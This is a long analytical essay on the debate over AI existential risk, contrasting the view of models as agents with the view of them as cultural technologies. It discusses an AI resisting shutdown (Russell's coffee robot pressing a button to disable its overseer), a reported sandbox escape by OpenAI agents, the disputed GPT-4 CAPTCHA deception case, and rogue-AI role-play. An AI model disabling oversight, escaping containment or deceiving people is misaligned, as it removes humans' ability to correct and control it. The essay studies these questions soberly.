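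Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has also debated Mitchell on a Munk Debates podcast, put a version of this to LeCun in an online exchange in 2019. He imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that would disable the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 5 per cent chance that the person switches the robot off, the robot can expect 0.95 points by leaving the button alone and 1 point by pressing it. A robot that maximises its expected reward therefore presses the button, even if it has no fear of death or love of power.

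LeCun replied that sensible designers would build safeguards into the objective. If the robot loses 10 points for disabling the person, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot won't press it. That works when the designers have anticipated the button. Russell's broader worry is that they will leave out something people care about, and that a capable system will sacrifice it completely to gain a little more of what they did include. Their main disagreement is whether people can specify objectives without dangerous gaps, and LeCun's point about baboons and orangutans, which he made again in 2023, does not address that question.

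The argument from instrumental convergence is also weaker than it first appears. Russell's robot maximises a reward that its designers wrote down, while a language model's behaviour comes from imitating text and several kinds of further training, which may not produce anything so single-minded. The claim that most goals lead to gaining resources is about all possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Even if a system's goals were random, a bias towards gaining resources need not make that outcome likely. Among a billion options, one could be a thousand times as likely as the average and still have only a one in a million chance.

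### Mitchell's essays on superintelligence

Mitchell had already criticised this way of thinking in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", her 2021 essay on the field's failed forecasts, which describes four fallacies. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Another is to assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, although walking through a crowd is harder to automate than playing chess. Researchers also mislead themselves with words such as "learn", "understand" and "goal", which suggest that a program does what a person does. Finally, they assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

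The first two fallacies lead people to expect the first premise to come true too soon, and they explain the optimism of the 1960s well. They fit the years since 2021 less well, because success at narrow tasks did broaden. The warning about words applies mainly to the second premise, and Mitchell gave Griffiths a good example. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not access the web and that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, so the plan credited to the model was partly the experimenter's.

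Mitchell's most important objection follows from the fallacy about the brain. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense about the world, and that it depends on having a body and growing up in a culture. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality that could be given any goal. If she is right, the kind of mind described by the orthogonality thesis could not exist.

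Mitchell often criticised Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is told to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and does so by getting rid of people. In a 2019 New York Times essay, she objected that a machine clever enough to do this would also have the common sense to know that nobody meant it. In Quanta Magazine in 2022, she again criticised thought experiments that combine superhuman abilities with a complete lack of humanlike common sense. Her criticism is fair for stories in which the machine misunderstands a simple request.

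The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without acting on it, as a con artist does with his victim's wishes. A model trained with a faulty reward could learn both what its developers meant and how to get the reward without doing it. Bengio made a similar point when he told Griffiths that it is very hard to ask a machine for exactly what we intend, and that the mismatch can grow. Better understanding would prevent accidents caused by misread instructions, but not those caused by a goal the developers instilled by mistake.

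Mitchell's objection may help her opponents. If intelligence is inseparable from desires and a sense of self, then AI systems will either never be generally intelligent or will acquire something like desires as they become so. She clearly believed the former in 2023. But somebody who accepts her theory and sees systems become more capable has reason to take the second possibility more seriously. It is safer to hold, as the orthogonality thesis allows, that a machine can be very capable and have no desires.

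The way language models are trained offers a better argument for optimism. Greg Kestin, a physicist who moderated a discussion of AI risk at Harvard in 2026, asked whether models that learn from human writing might be better placed to interpret human goals and values than earlier kinds of AI. If so, the third premise would be less likely, though the con artist is a problem here too. This argument also follows more naturally than Mitchell's claim about bodies from the view that models are made out of human culture.

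### What "it is not an agent" rules out

Mitchell's statement that AI systems have no agency counts against the second premise only if it means that they cannot pursue a goal through a long series of actions. The coffee robot, like a chess program, needs no desires to pursue its goal. The chatbots of June 2023 mostly could not carry out a long series of actions by themselves. In the CAPTCHA case, a person typed in GPT-4's requests, a job that an ordinary program now does inside an AI agent.

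The claim is a much weaker argument against the other routes to catastrophe that the speakers discussed, because none of them requires an AI with its own goals.

| Route | Where the goal comes from | Does a lack of desires rule it out? | Mitchell's reply in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | Training or instructions | Only if the system also can't pursue a goal | AI has no agency and is a tool |
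| Malicious use | A person | No | Society is resilient |
| Accident | No one intends the harm | No | The harms are real but not existential |
| Being outcompeted | Companies, armies and governments | No | AI won't become capable or autonomous enough |

AI can cause an accident without being an agent. A program that wrongly reports a missile attack has no goals, but it could start a nuclear war if commanders believed it. The likelihood of such accidents depends on how people use AI, and correctly describing the program as a tool would not make anyone safer if people still trusted it too much.

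Mitchell thought malicious use was the only plausible scenario Griffiths offered her, but she doubted that even this was existential, because institutions and technologies form layers that protect society from sudden shocks. This may be true, but it is a claim about society, and nothing in the study of concepts or abstraction supports it. LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He cited the use of AI to remove terrorist propaganda from social media. That example isn't very reassuring, because a filter can miss thousands of posts a day without disaster, while a few misses by a defence against engineered diseases could be disastrous.

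Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, showed how little the claim rules out in a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Kaplan puts extinction by AI in the same class as an alien landing, and objects whenever anyone talks as if AI systems had independent goals. But he thinks they may already amount to artificial general intelligence, and he readily agrees that they can be misused and do a lot of damage. He compares them to a toy that a child could choke on, which is dangerous even though it has no intentions. The comparison is sensible as a view of product safety, but it leaves open how much damage a very capable product could do.

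### What surveys show about disagreement

Mitchell has warned against loose claims about what experts believe. In 2023 she traced the popular statement that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI to fewer than 200 answers to one survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that a later survey reached 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very large estimates.

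Estimates also vary between kinds of expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction through AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. Specialists know more about AI, but they may also have chosen the subject because it worried them. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years.

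None of these surveys gives separate figures for cognitive scientists, so they can't show whether that group is more sceptical than computer scientists. Gopnik, Mitchell and Marcus are prominent but not necessarily representative. Hinton, who has a degree in experimental psychology, is one of the best-known people on the other side.

Kestin and Soares also surveyed the audience at their own event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares gave a talk and Kestin raised counterarguments in the discussion that followed. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent; 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The 25 respondents from universities did not differ significantly from the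 other 64.

These high numbers are weak evidence of how worried people are in general, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. The question also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which is part of the fifth premise. The changes are more interesting, though the speaker co-wrote the study. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, while nine of the fifteen people who knew little about the subject raised theirs. In Toronto, where both sides had equal time, the audience moved slightly the other way.

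### The participants since 2023

LeCun made the boldest forecast of the four. He told Griffiths that within five years, language models that predict one token after another would give way to something easier to control that could reason and perhaps plan. The forecast runs until June 2028 but doesn't look promising, because developers have taught models that still predict tokens to reason and plan to a considerable extent. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that pursues his alternative, and he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His expectation that developers would keep weaker systems safely in a sandbox has fared worse, since OpenAI's agents escaped theirs during a test in July 2026.

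Tegmark told Griffiths that many people thought superhuman intelligence might arrive in two years or even one. It had not arrived by 2025. Tegmark's demands have grown since the pause letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

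Mitchell admitted this year that she was surprised by how far AI has come, which weakens her case against the first premise. On the second premise, her 2026 essay in The Yale Review takes much the same position she took in Toronto. She told Griffiths that AI would not soon be able to replace people in every part of life. She has been right so far, but the motion did not require AI to be that capable.

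Bengio said in 2023 that GPT-4 was like human intuition, blurting out answers without deliberating first. He thought that the ability to deliberate might take years or decades to add. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 fifteen months later. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without acting in the world. He therefore agrees with Mitchell that an AI that isn't an agent would be much safer, but he doesn't think that companies are building one.

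## The 2025 Science article on cultural and social technologies

Bengio's worry that companies are building agents would be misplaced if the systems they sell are not agents. An article in Science on 14 March 2025 made that case. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote it with the statistician Cosma Shalizi of Carnegie Mellon University, the sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago, and Gopnik. In four pages, they extended Gopnik's comparison of models with libraries to include markets and bureaucracies, and concluded that the usual debate about models as intelligent agents is "fundamentally misconceived".

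### From human text to a usable summary

The argument starts with the data used to train models. By about 2000, people had digitized nearly all their text, pictures and video, and developers train models on a large part of it. Later, tens of thousands of workers rate the models' answers, and users need their own knowledge to write useful prompts. The authors credit the models' success more to this human material than to the fairly simple algorithms that process it.

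"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" describes a model as a summary of its training material that can produce new text. The summary is lossy, like a JPEG photograph, which saves space by permanently discarding detail. It is also unusually easy to work with, because a model can turn a book's ornate prose into plain language, while a library catalogue can only point to the book.

Print and libraries pass information on, while markets, bureaucracies and elections also condense what millions of people know and want into something simple that others can act on. The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices this way. Someone buying bread doesn't need to know about the harvest or the baker's rent, because the price already reflects both. "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" calls these institutions social technologies and argues that models belong with both groups,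 because they pass information on and also reorganise it.

The last step of the argument separates all these technologies from agents. People and other animals can perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise them as evidence accumulates, and design new goals. According to the article, AI models lack these capacities, and making them larger will not supply them. It gives the example of false statements, which persist because the models "have no conception of truth and falsity". The article says people still see chatbots as agents because invented characters have always been a good way to pass on information, and it calls chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

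"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" opens by arguing that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as intelligent agents, which leaves room for a system that is partly one. It later makes the stronger claim that the models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents". It accepts that an artificial system could in principle have humanlike abilities, since brains do, but treats such systems as hypothetical and a separate subject.

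### What a grade of grain leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea of a lossy summary in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They borrow the term "coarse-graining" from the study of complex systems, where it means a simplified description that keeps a few features of something complicated and ignores the rest. Many different situations get the same description, so nobody can work back from the description to the situation. For example, macaques create a coarse-graining when they exchange signals of submission. The troop ends up with a rough shared ranking of who would beat whom, and no animal has to remember every encounter.

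The article's best example comes from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants could not inspect every sack of grain in a national market, so the trade sorted grain into a few broad grades. Buyers could then rely on the grade instead of inspecting the grain, which helped all honest traders but helped the owners of grain elevators, the buildings where grain was stored, most of all. They bought grain from farmers by grade, then added just enough good grain to poor grain to get the mixture into a better grade.

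Suppose, for example, that the top grade allowed up to 3 per cent dirt and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sold for $0.80. An elevator owner who bought 1,000 bushels with 1 per cent dirt and 1,000 bushels with 5 per cent would pay $1,800. Mixed together, the 2,000 bushels would contain 3 per cent dirt and would all sell as top grade for $2,000. The owner would gain $200 because the grade didn't record how far the clean grain was below the limit, and the farmer who grew that grain would get nothing for the difference. Farmers felt that someone was stealing from them, but they had trouble explaining how a technical-looking system did it.

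Language models leave things out in a less visible way. Developers train a statistical model to do well on average, which favours common cases over rare ones. Suppose 98 of every 100 questions are common and 2 are rare. A change that makes the model 1 point more accurate on common questions and 20 points less accurate on rare ones still raises its average, by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58 points. People who ask the rare questions then get wrong answers more often, possibly with no warning that the model is unreliable on those questions.

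Farrell and Shalizi apply this to governments that want models to read public comments on proposed rules. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that software is good at grouping common complaints but poor at noticing the one letter about a problem nobody had thought of, which may be the most valuable. They are probably right about this tendency, but they don't measure it. A model that reads every letter might still find more of these problems than an official who has time for a few dozen.

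Farrell and Shalizi also argue that people adapt to a summary once their careers depend on it. Leaders in Beijing have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders turn to reports written by a language model, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to start manipulating the documents the model reads, but don't predict which side would gain.

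### Users and authors

A month after the Science article, Shalizi sharpened the cultural view in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025), which describes a language model as a link between its user and the people who wrote its training texts. An applicant who asks a chatbot for a covering letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and a programmer who asks how to search a file for a pattern is dealing with the people who used to answer such questions on the website Stack Overflow. Researchers with access to a model and its training texts can use a technique called influence functions to estimate which documents influenced an answer, so the link is more than a figure of speech.

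A library keeps authors' names on their books, but a chatbot's user sees only the machine, so the authors lose credit as well as money. Shalizi treats the fear of runaway AI as a similar confusion. Paper card catalogues also put readers in touch with other minds, and he writes that worrying about uncontrollable language models makes about as much sense as having nightmares about the catalogues "going feral".

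Gopnik makes the point by offering the folk tale of stone soup in place of the golem. In the version she told in Los Angeles, according to the John Templeton Foundation, travellers claim that they can make soup from stones alone. The villagers gradually add carrots, onions and a chicken, which make the soup rich without any magic in the stones. She had already paired the two stories in *The Golem vs. Stone Soup*, an invited talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference (Gopnik, 2024).

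The soup story and the cultural view do not imply that AI is unimportant. Gopnik said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that a kitten is an intelligent agent, but bringing one home probably won't change the world much, whereas print changed it radically. Farrell and colleagues likewise say that models have more potential impact if they are a cultural technology.

### Four versions of the cultural view

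Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, distinguishes four versions of the claim that language models are cultural technologies. They differ on whether the question of agency matters at all.

Farrell calls the first of the four versions "Gopnikism", a name Shalizi thinks he coined. It holds that models pass on what people have discovered, and it is the view behind the 2023 experiments. Of the four, it makes the firmest claim about what models cannot do.

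The second version, interactionism, is mainly about readers. The anthropologist Scott Atran has argued that people believe in gods partly because their minds evolved to detect predators and other agents quickly, and so find faces in clouds and intentions in storms. Chatbots trigger the same response. Some writers in this tradition expect people to resist AI propaganda because they are good at spotting flaws in other people's arguments. Others fear that people will accept a model's false statements because they are the most plausible guesses available.

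The literary scholar Leif Weatherby is Farrell's main example of the third version, structuralism. Weatherby treats language as a system whose most important properties do not depend on the world it describes or on what speakers intend. On this view, a model that has captured the system produces culture even if it understands nothing, and its lack of contact with the world, which Gopnik regards as the models' great defect, matters little.

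The fourth version, role play, comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A person playing twenty questions picks an object and answers questions about it. A language model need not pick one at the start, so many objects remain possible, each answer rules some out, and an object emerges only at the end. The three researchers think the same is true of a chatbot's character. The model's training texts contain countless characters, and the conversation narrows them down. Some are rogue AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and a suitable prompt will bring one out.

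Shanahan and his co-authors deny that this reveals a hidden schemer behind the character. That is reassuring about the model's nature, but less so about what it may do. A chatbot playing a rogue AI produces alarming text, but if the model has tools and can carry out the character's next move, the role-play has real effects. According to Farrell, Shanahan thinks the distinction between playing a role and meaning it will become less clear as such systems act more directly in the world.

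### Risks in the foreground and the background

The cultural view changes which dangers people look at first. Farrell and colleagues take most of their examples from history, and the table lists them alongside examples from Gopnik's talk and the 2026 essay.

| Risk | Earlier parallel | How it arises with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform | Models do best on what is common in their training data |
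| Power over summaries | Grain grades in Chicago | Those who build and own the models influence what the summary leaves out |
| Damage to people who produce knowledge | The crisis in local newspapers and academic journals | Owners of models profit from cheap access to other people's work |
| Misinformation | Scandalous pamphlets in the early days of print | Models produce fluent text with no sense of what is true |
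| Lost jobs | Clerks, typists and human "computers" | Models do some office and professional work |

"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" leaves open how several of these will turn out. Models might make culture more uniform, or developers might train models on different perspectives and let them debate, which could produce new connections between ideas. John Stuart Mill similarly hoped that trade would expose people to other ways of life, at a time when others feared its effects. Earlier technologies became safer only because people spent a long time building institutions to control them, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banks. Gopnik wants the same for AI. She says that even opening a hot-dog stand means complying with all sorts of regulations, and asks for legislation on liability for false statements, payment for creators and the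 power of a few companies.

The view gives less attention to the possibility that AI systems escape control. The article also leaves out the use of models to make weapons or attack computer networks, although neither requires the model to be an agent. A model that summarizes what people know can include what they know about poisons. The comparison with libraries could easily have covered this risk, since governments already restrict access to some documents.

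Farrell and colleagues go further and say that the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from real problems. They give no evidence for this in the article, but the 2026 essay includes some. After the 2024 US election, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's government cost-cutting project, whether firing many expert staff might harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026. The conversation shows that belief in imminent superintelligence can lead to bad decisions, but it doesn't show that fear of losing control of AI does, since someone with that fear would have had good reason to keep the experts.

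### Training on results

The article's account of models as summaries fits pretraining, but reinforcement learning with a checkable result can move a model away from what people usually write. Suppose 70 per cent of human solutions to a programming problem use a method that always fails and 30 per cent use one that always works. In pretraining, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model uses the two methods in the same proportions. If the model chose the working method 99 per cent of the time, the penalty would rise to 3.23, because it would predict human solutions poorly. With reinforcement learning that gives one point for each working solution, the same change raises the average reward from 0.30 to 0.99.

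The objection is that a model trained in this way learns partly from the results of its own actions, which the *Science* article attributes only to agents. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in *The New Atlantis* in the summer of 2024, made an early version of this objection. Its clearest example involves a fusion reactor rather than a language model. Researchers at Princeton wanted to keep the magnetic field that holds the hot plasma from tearing. They trained one network on experimental data to predict tears, then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to adjust the field, scoring it with the first network's predictions. They did not program in the equations of physics. What the second network learned came ultimately from measurements and could not have been learned from text.

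Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning only from human ratings, which they count as one more way people's judgment gets into the model. That is fair for ratings, but it does not cover rewards from an automatic check, even though OpenAI had released o1 six months before the article appeared. Shalizi notices part of this gap in a footnote to his 2025 post. He grants that developers can deliberately train a model away from the patterns in its texts, says that human ratings already do this to some extent, and calls the possibilities huge.

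The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Gopnik on the omission in an October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler. He said that reasoning models now prove some theorems and make small scientific discoveries almost daily. Gopnik replied that they work the same way as earlier models, by finding patterns in the steps people have written down for solving problems and reproducing those patterns elsewhere. She compared them to a child who has learned the formula for multiplication.

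Her answer explains where many of the steps come from, but not why the model uses one set of steps instead of another. The child in her example copies a formula because a teacher wrote it on the board, but a child who tries twenty methods and keeps the ones that give the right answer is also learning from results, even if every method came from a book. A defender could correctly add that people still choose the tasks and write the checks, so the goals still come from people, but the defender would then be conceding that the system is learning to reach goals.

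Gopnik also told Cowen that she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and discovered something nobody around it knew. GPT-5 came close in its tests on the nexiom machine because it chose its own experiments, but the researchers who built the machine already knew the answer.

### An army is a social technology too

The article's argument also assumes that a cultural or social technology can't be a goal-directed system, but its own comparisons suggest that something can be both. An army is a bureaucracy that coordinates thousands of people through ranks, reports and maps that leave out most of the detail, and it also pursues goals such as capturing cities. Describing it as a way of processing information doesn't make it any less dangerous to the people in those cities.

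Farrell and Shalizi say that markets and bureaucracies have nothing one could reasonably call intentions, and that people only talk as though they had. One could likewise say that an army's goals belong to its generals. But a system can work steadily towards a result that its parts do not have in mind. Shalizi gives an example. In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to try out the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, before their computer had arrived. They wrote its rules on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, each of whom acted as one part of the program. The group proved the theorems, though the children, the youngest of whom was nine, did not need to want a proof or recognise one.

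Shalizi denies that language models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and turns on the heating until they match. His denial makes sense for a model that answers one question and stops, but not for an agent that keeps repairing a program until the tests pass. He anticipates this objection, saying that a prompt to act as an agent only makes a model produce the text that would follow a description of one. But when the model runs in a loop with tools, some of that text consists of commands that the computer carries out.

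In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he and Farrell make the more technical argument that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers". Training adjusts a model's parameters to get the best score, but the finished model does not search for the best outcome when it runs. They add that models tend to become less coherent as they reason for longer, citing research that describes them as a "hot mess". This is a good reason to doubt that today's systems resemble Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which calculated the most rewarding action and took it.

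Language models' failure to optimise is a poor reason to deny that they pursue goals. The essay relies heavily on Simon's view that people also satisfice rather than optimise, meaning that they look for something good enough and then stop. People with limited information and muddled priorities still build bridges and rob banks, so a system that pursues a goal imperfectly can reach it, or do damage on the way.

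Farrell and Shalizi come closest to the people they criticise when they discuss how to state a goal. Bureaucracies have to weigh aims that can't be measured in a common unit. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. Optimisation requires a number, and that number usually leaves out part of the goal. Netflix researchers who wanted a system to generate good art had it maximise the hours people spent watching. Russell and others who fear powerful AI worry about the same gap between the number and the goal.

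### Second-hand knowledge

The view also depends heavily on where a model's information comes from. Shalizi uses historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which people store in shared forms such as the alphabet. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet learn it. Shalizi thinks models offer stored intellect but no creative intelligence.

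Suppose he is right. A burglar who learned everything about locks from library books has discovered nothing, but can still break into a house. Most skilled work, honest or criminal, uses methods that someone else worked out. Where a system's knowledge comes from limits what it can do only if the task needs something nobody has written down, and many harmful tasks don't.

Defenders of the cultural view have good grounds for saying that a system's origin helps to predict how it will fail. A model that has learned from text should do worse where text is scarce, as the tests with unusual ciphers confirmed, and it will pick up the errors and clichés of its sources. The stone soup story is a good account of who supplied the material a model learned from, but anyone who wants to know whether the model is safe to use will have to test it.

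### Exploit, explore and care

Gopnik also answers the objection about reinforcement learning by rejecting the idea of a single general intelligence that a creature has more or less of. She thinks there are several kinds of intelligence, which interfere with each other. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* reports her account of the first two. Exploit intelligence is the ability to set a goal, make a plan and act on it. Explore intelligence is the ability to find out how the world works by trying things, without any particular goal. In a lecture at Berkeley in November 2025, which UC Berkeley News (2026) published the following April, she added an "intelligence of care". She said that a system with humanlike intelligence would have to develop over time, looked after by people or by other intelligent agents.

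Reinforcement learning fits exploit intelligence well, so Gopnik can accept that it gives models this kind of intelligence and still say that they lack exploration and care.

Gopnik's theory connects exploration and care. On Conversations with Tyler, she described a video of her two-year-old son trying to eat a whole avocado with a spoon. He banged the spoon on the side of the avocado, picked the fruit up and turned it over, and mostly got nothing to eat. A system rewarded for each mouthful would soon drop most of these experiments. The child could keep experimenting because somebody else was going to feed him, and the experiments taught him about spoons. Gopnik argues that protective caregivers let children behave in more varied ways, and that childhood exists partly for this purpose.

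The line between exploiting and exploring is less sharp in machines. Reinforcement learning works only if a model varies its attempts, because a model that always did the same thing would never find a better way. But that variation serves a reward that someone has set, while the boy with the avocado was finding out things nobody had asked him to. Her claim still holds if it means that today's models do little exploring for its own sake.

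With this vocabulary, Gopnik has clarified her view of intelligence without changing it. She was already contrasting exploit and explore intelligence in *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, a Preposterous Universe podcast from March 2025, the month the Science article appeared. *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, her essay for the website Edge, likewise distinguishes the wide search of childhood from the "focused, goal-directed planning" that comes later.

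In the Science article, the list of things that agents can do ends with designing new goals, so "agent" there means something close to a system with goals of its own. A language model may well not be an agent by that standard. But setting a goal, planning and acting is goal-directed behaviour, which is all that the argument for existential risk means by pursuing goals. Exploration and care would make a machine resemble a child. A machine with neither, trained only to reach whatever target it has, is closer to the dangerous artificial agent of the golem story than to a cultural technology.

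## The 2026 Nature article on artificial general intelligence

Less than a year after Farrell, Gopnik and their colleagues argued in Science that language models are cultural technologies, four researchers argued in Nature that these models already have general intelligence. Both groups say that the models form no goals of their own, so they disagree less about the systems than their conclusions suggest. They differ on whether intelligence requires such goals and whether behaviour is enough to show that a system is intelligent.

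### Judging models as we judge people

The Nature comment, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, appeared on 2 February 2026. Chen is a philosopher of science, Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. They discussed the question for a year at the University of California, San Diego, according to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university.

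Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. They refine it to "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. They use clear cases to establish what counts as sufficient, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however well it calculates. They admit that any exact threshold in between would be arbitrary. They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman abilities.

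In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the 2026 *Nature* article judges models as we judge one another. We use people's conversation and problem-solving to infer that they understand, without looking inside their heads, and the evidence accumulates. The article sorts the evidence about models into a Turing-test tier, an expert tier and a superhuman tier. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which the article doesn't consider necessary for general intelligence because few people achieve them. It argues that leading models have passed the other two tiers.

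The evidence for the Turing-test tier includes a March 2025 experiment by two other researchers in San Diego, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. But Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and it did much worse without that instruction. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words back into questions, was picked 23 per cent of the time. Benjamin Bergen thinks that models' behaviour already shows some intelligence, but he also asks how much behaviour can prove, and ELIZA's score is a good reason to ask. The result of such a test depends partly on the judges, as it did with Clever Hans's audiences.

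### The standard objections

The table sets several of Chen and colleagues' answers beside replies to them, most of which come from philosophers who commented on Daily Nous.

| Objection to models | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | A world model only needs to predict what would happen if things were different | Predicting in words may not carry over to acting |
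| They have no body | People would call an alien on the radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking had a body, and some human cognitive tasks need one |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only answered questions | Forming new goals in new situations may be part of general intelligence |
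| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too | People can often tell where their knowledge runs out |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years plays as well as one who took a year to reach the same level | A slow learner does worse when the task is new |

The answer about goals matters most for AI risk. Chen and his co-authors grant that models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. Will Conner, who raised the objection on Daily Nous, thinks this may mean that models are not general intelligences. He and Chen's group agree on what models lack, so their dispute is about the word "intelligence". Neither denies that an agent keeps pursuing a task once a user has started it. Danks, one of Chen's co-authors, warns that developers are building systems that can affect the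 world without a human in between.

### A table with every answer

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the Nature article's method fails from the start. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could handle any task that a person can do by typing, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He argues that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know that human brains produced their answers, just as a shopper trusts a glance to identify fruit in a grocery store but wouldn't if they knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

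Maudlin is right that good answers don't logically prove intelligence. But a language model can't be a lookup table of stored answers. Suppose a message is 100 tokens long and only ten tokens would make sense at each point. There are 10¹⁰⁰ such messages, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with a few trillion parameters has to work out nearly all its answers instead of storing them. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table, and says language models show how an unintelligent system can give good answers at a much smaller size. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

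### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender has a more specific reason for doubt. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, written as a set of pairs (e, i). "It's cold in here" can be a remark about the temperature or a request to close the window. To understand the sentence, a listener works out the intention i from the expression e. A model trained on text alone is given only the expressions, so Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn what they mean.

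They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands talk to each other by an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the people itself. It manages small talk, but when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it cannot help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", because it strings together linguistic forms it has observed, based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

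Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender can still deny that they understand the advice, but then the argument no longer implies that the woman on the island will notice anything wrong. The argument also applies only to models trained on form alone. A model that writes a command to delete a file, runs it and finds the file gone has learned something about what the command does, though nothing about anyone's intentions.

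The argument may still explain some failures. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, invited replies to the Nature comment in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) and pointed out that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He says this is because models learn from written decisions, while judges often have reasons they don't write down.

Other contributors repeated the claim that models can only interpolate. Another, who has written about language models with Millière, replied that almost every new input to a large network counts as extrapolation. For example, with 1,000 training examples, a new one has a 999 in 1,001 chance of falling within the range already seen on any one measurement. With 10,000 independent measurements, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is (999/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Models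 that handle new inputs well are therefore extrapolating in the literal sense. Marcus's version of the claim needs some other measure of distance from the training data.

### Command of language and thinking with it

In the 2024 paper *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, the linguist Kyle Mahowald, the psychologist Anna Ivanova and colleagues drew a more useful distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language together with other abilities, such as logic, causal reasoning and an understanding of other people. Choosing "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes only formal competence, while working out whether someone without the keys can get at the papers in the cabinet takes functional competence.

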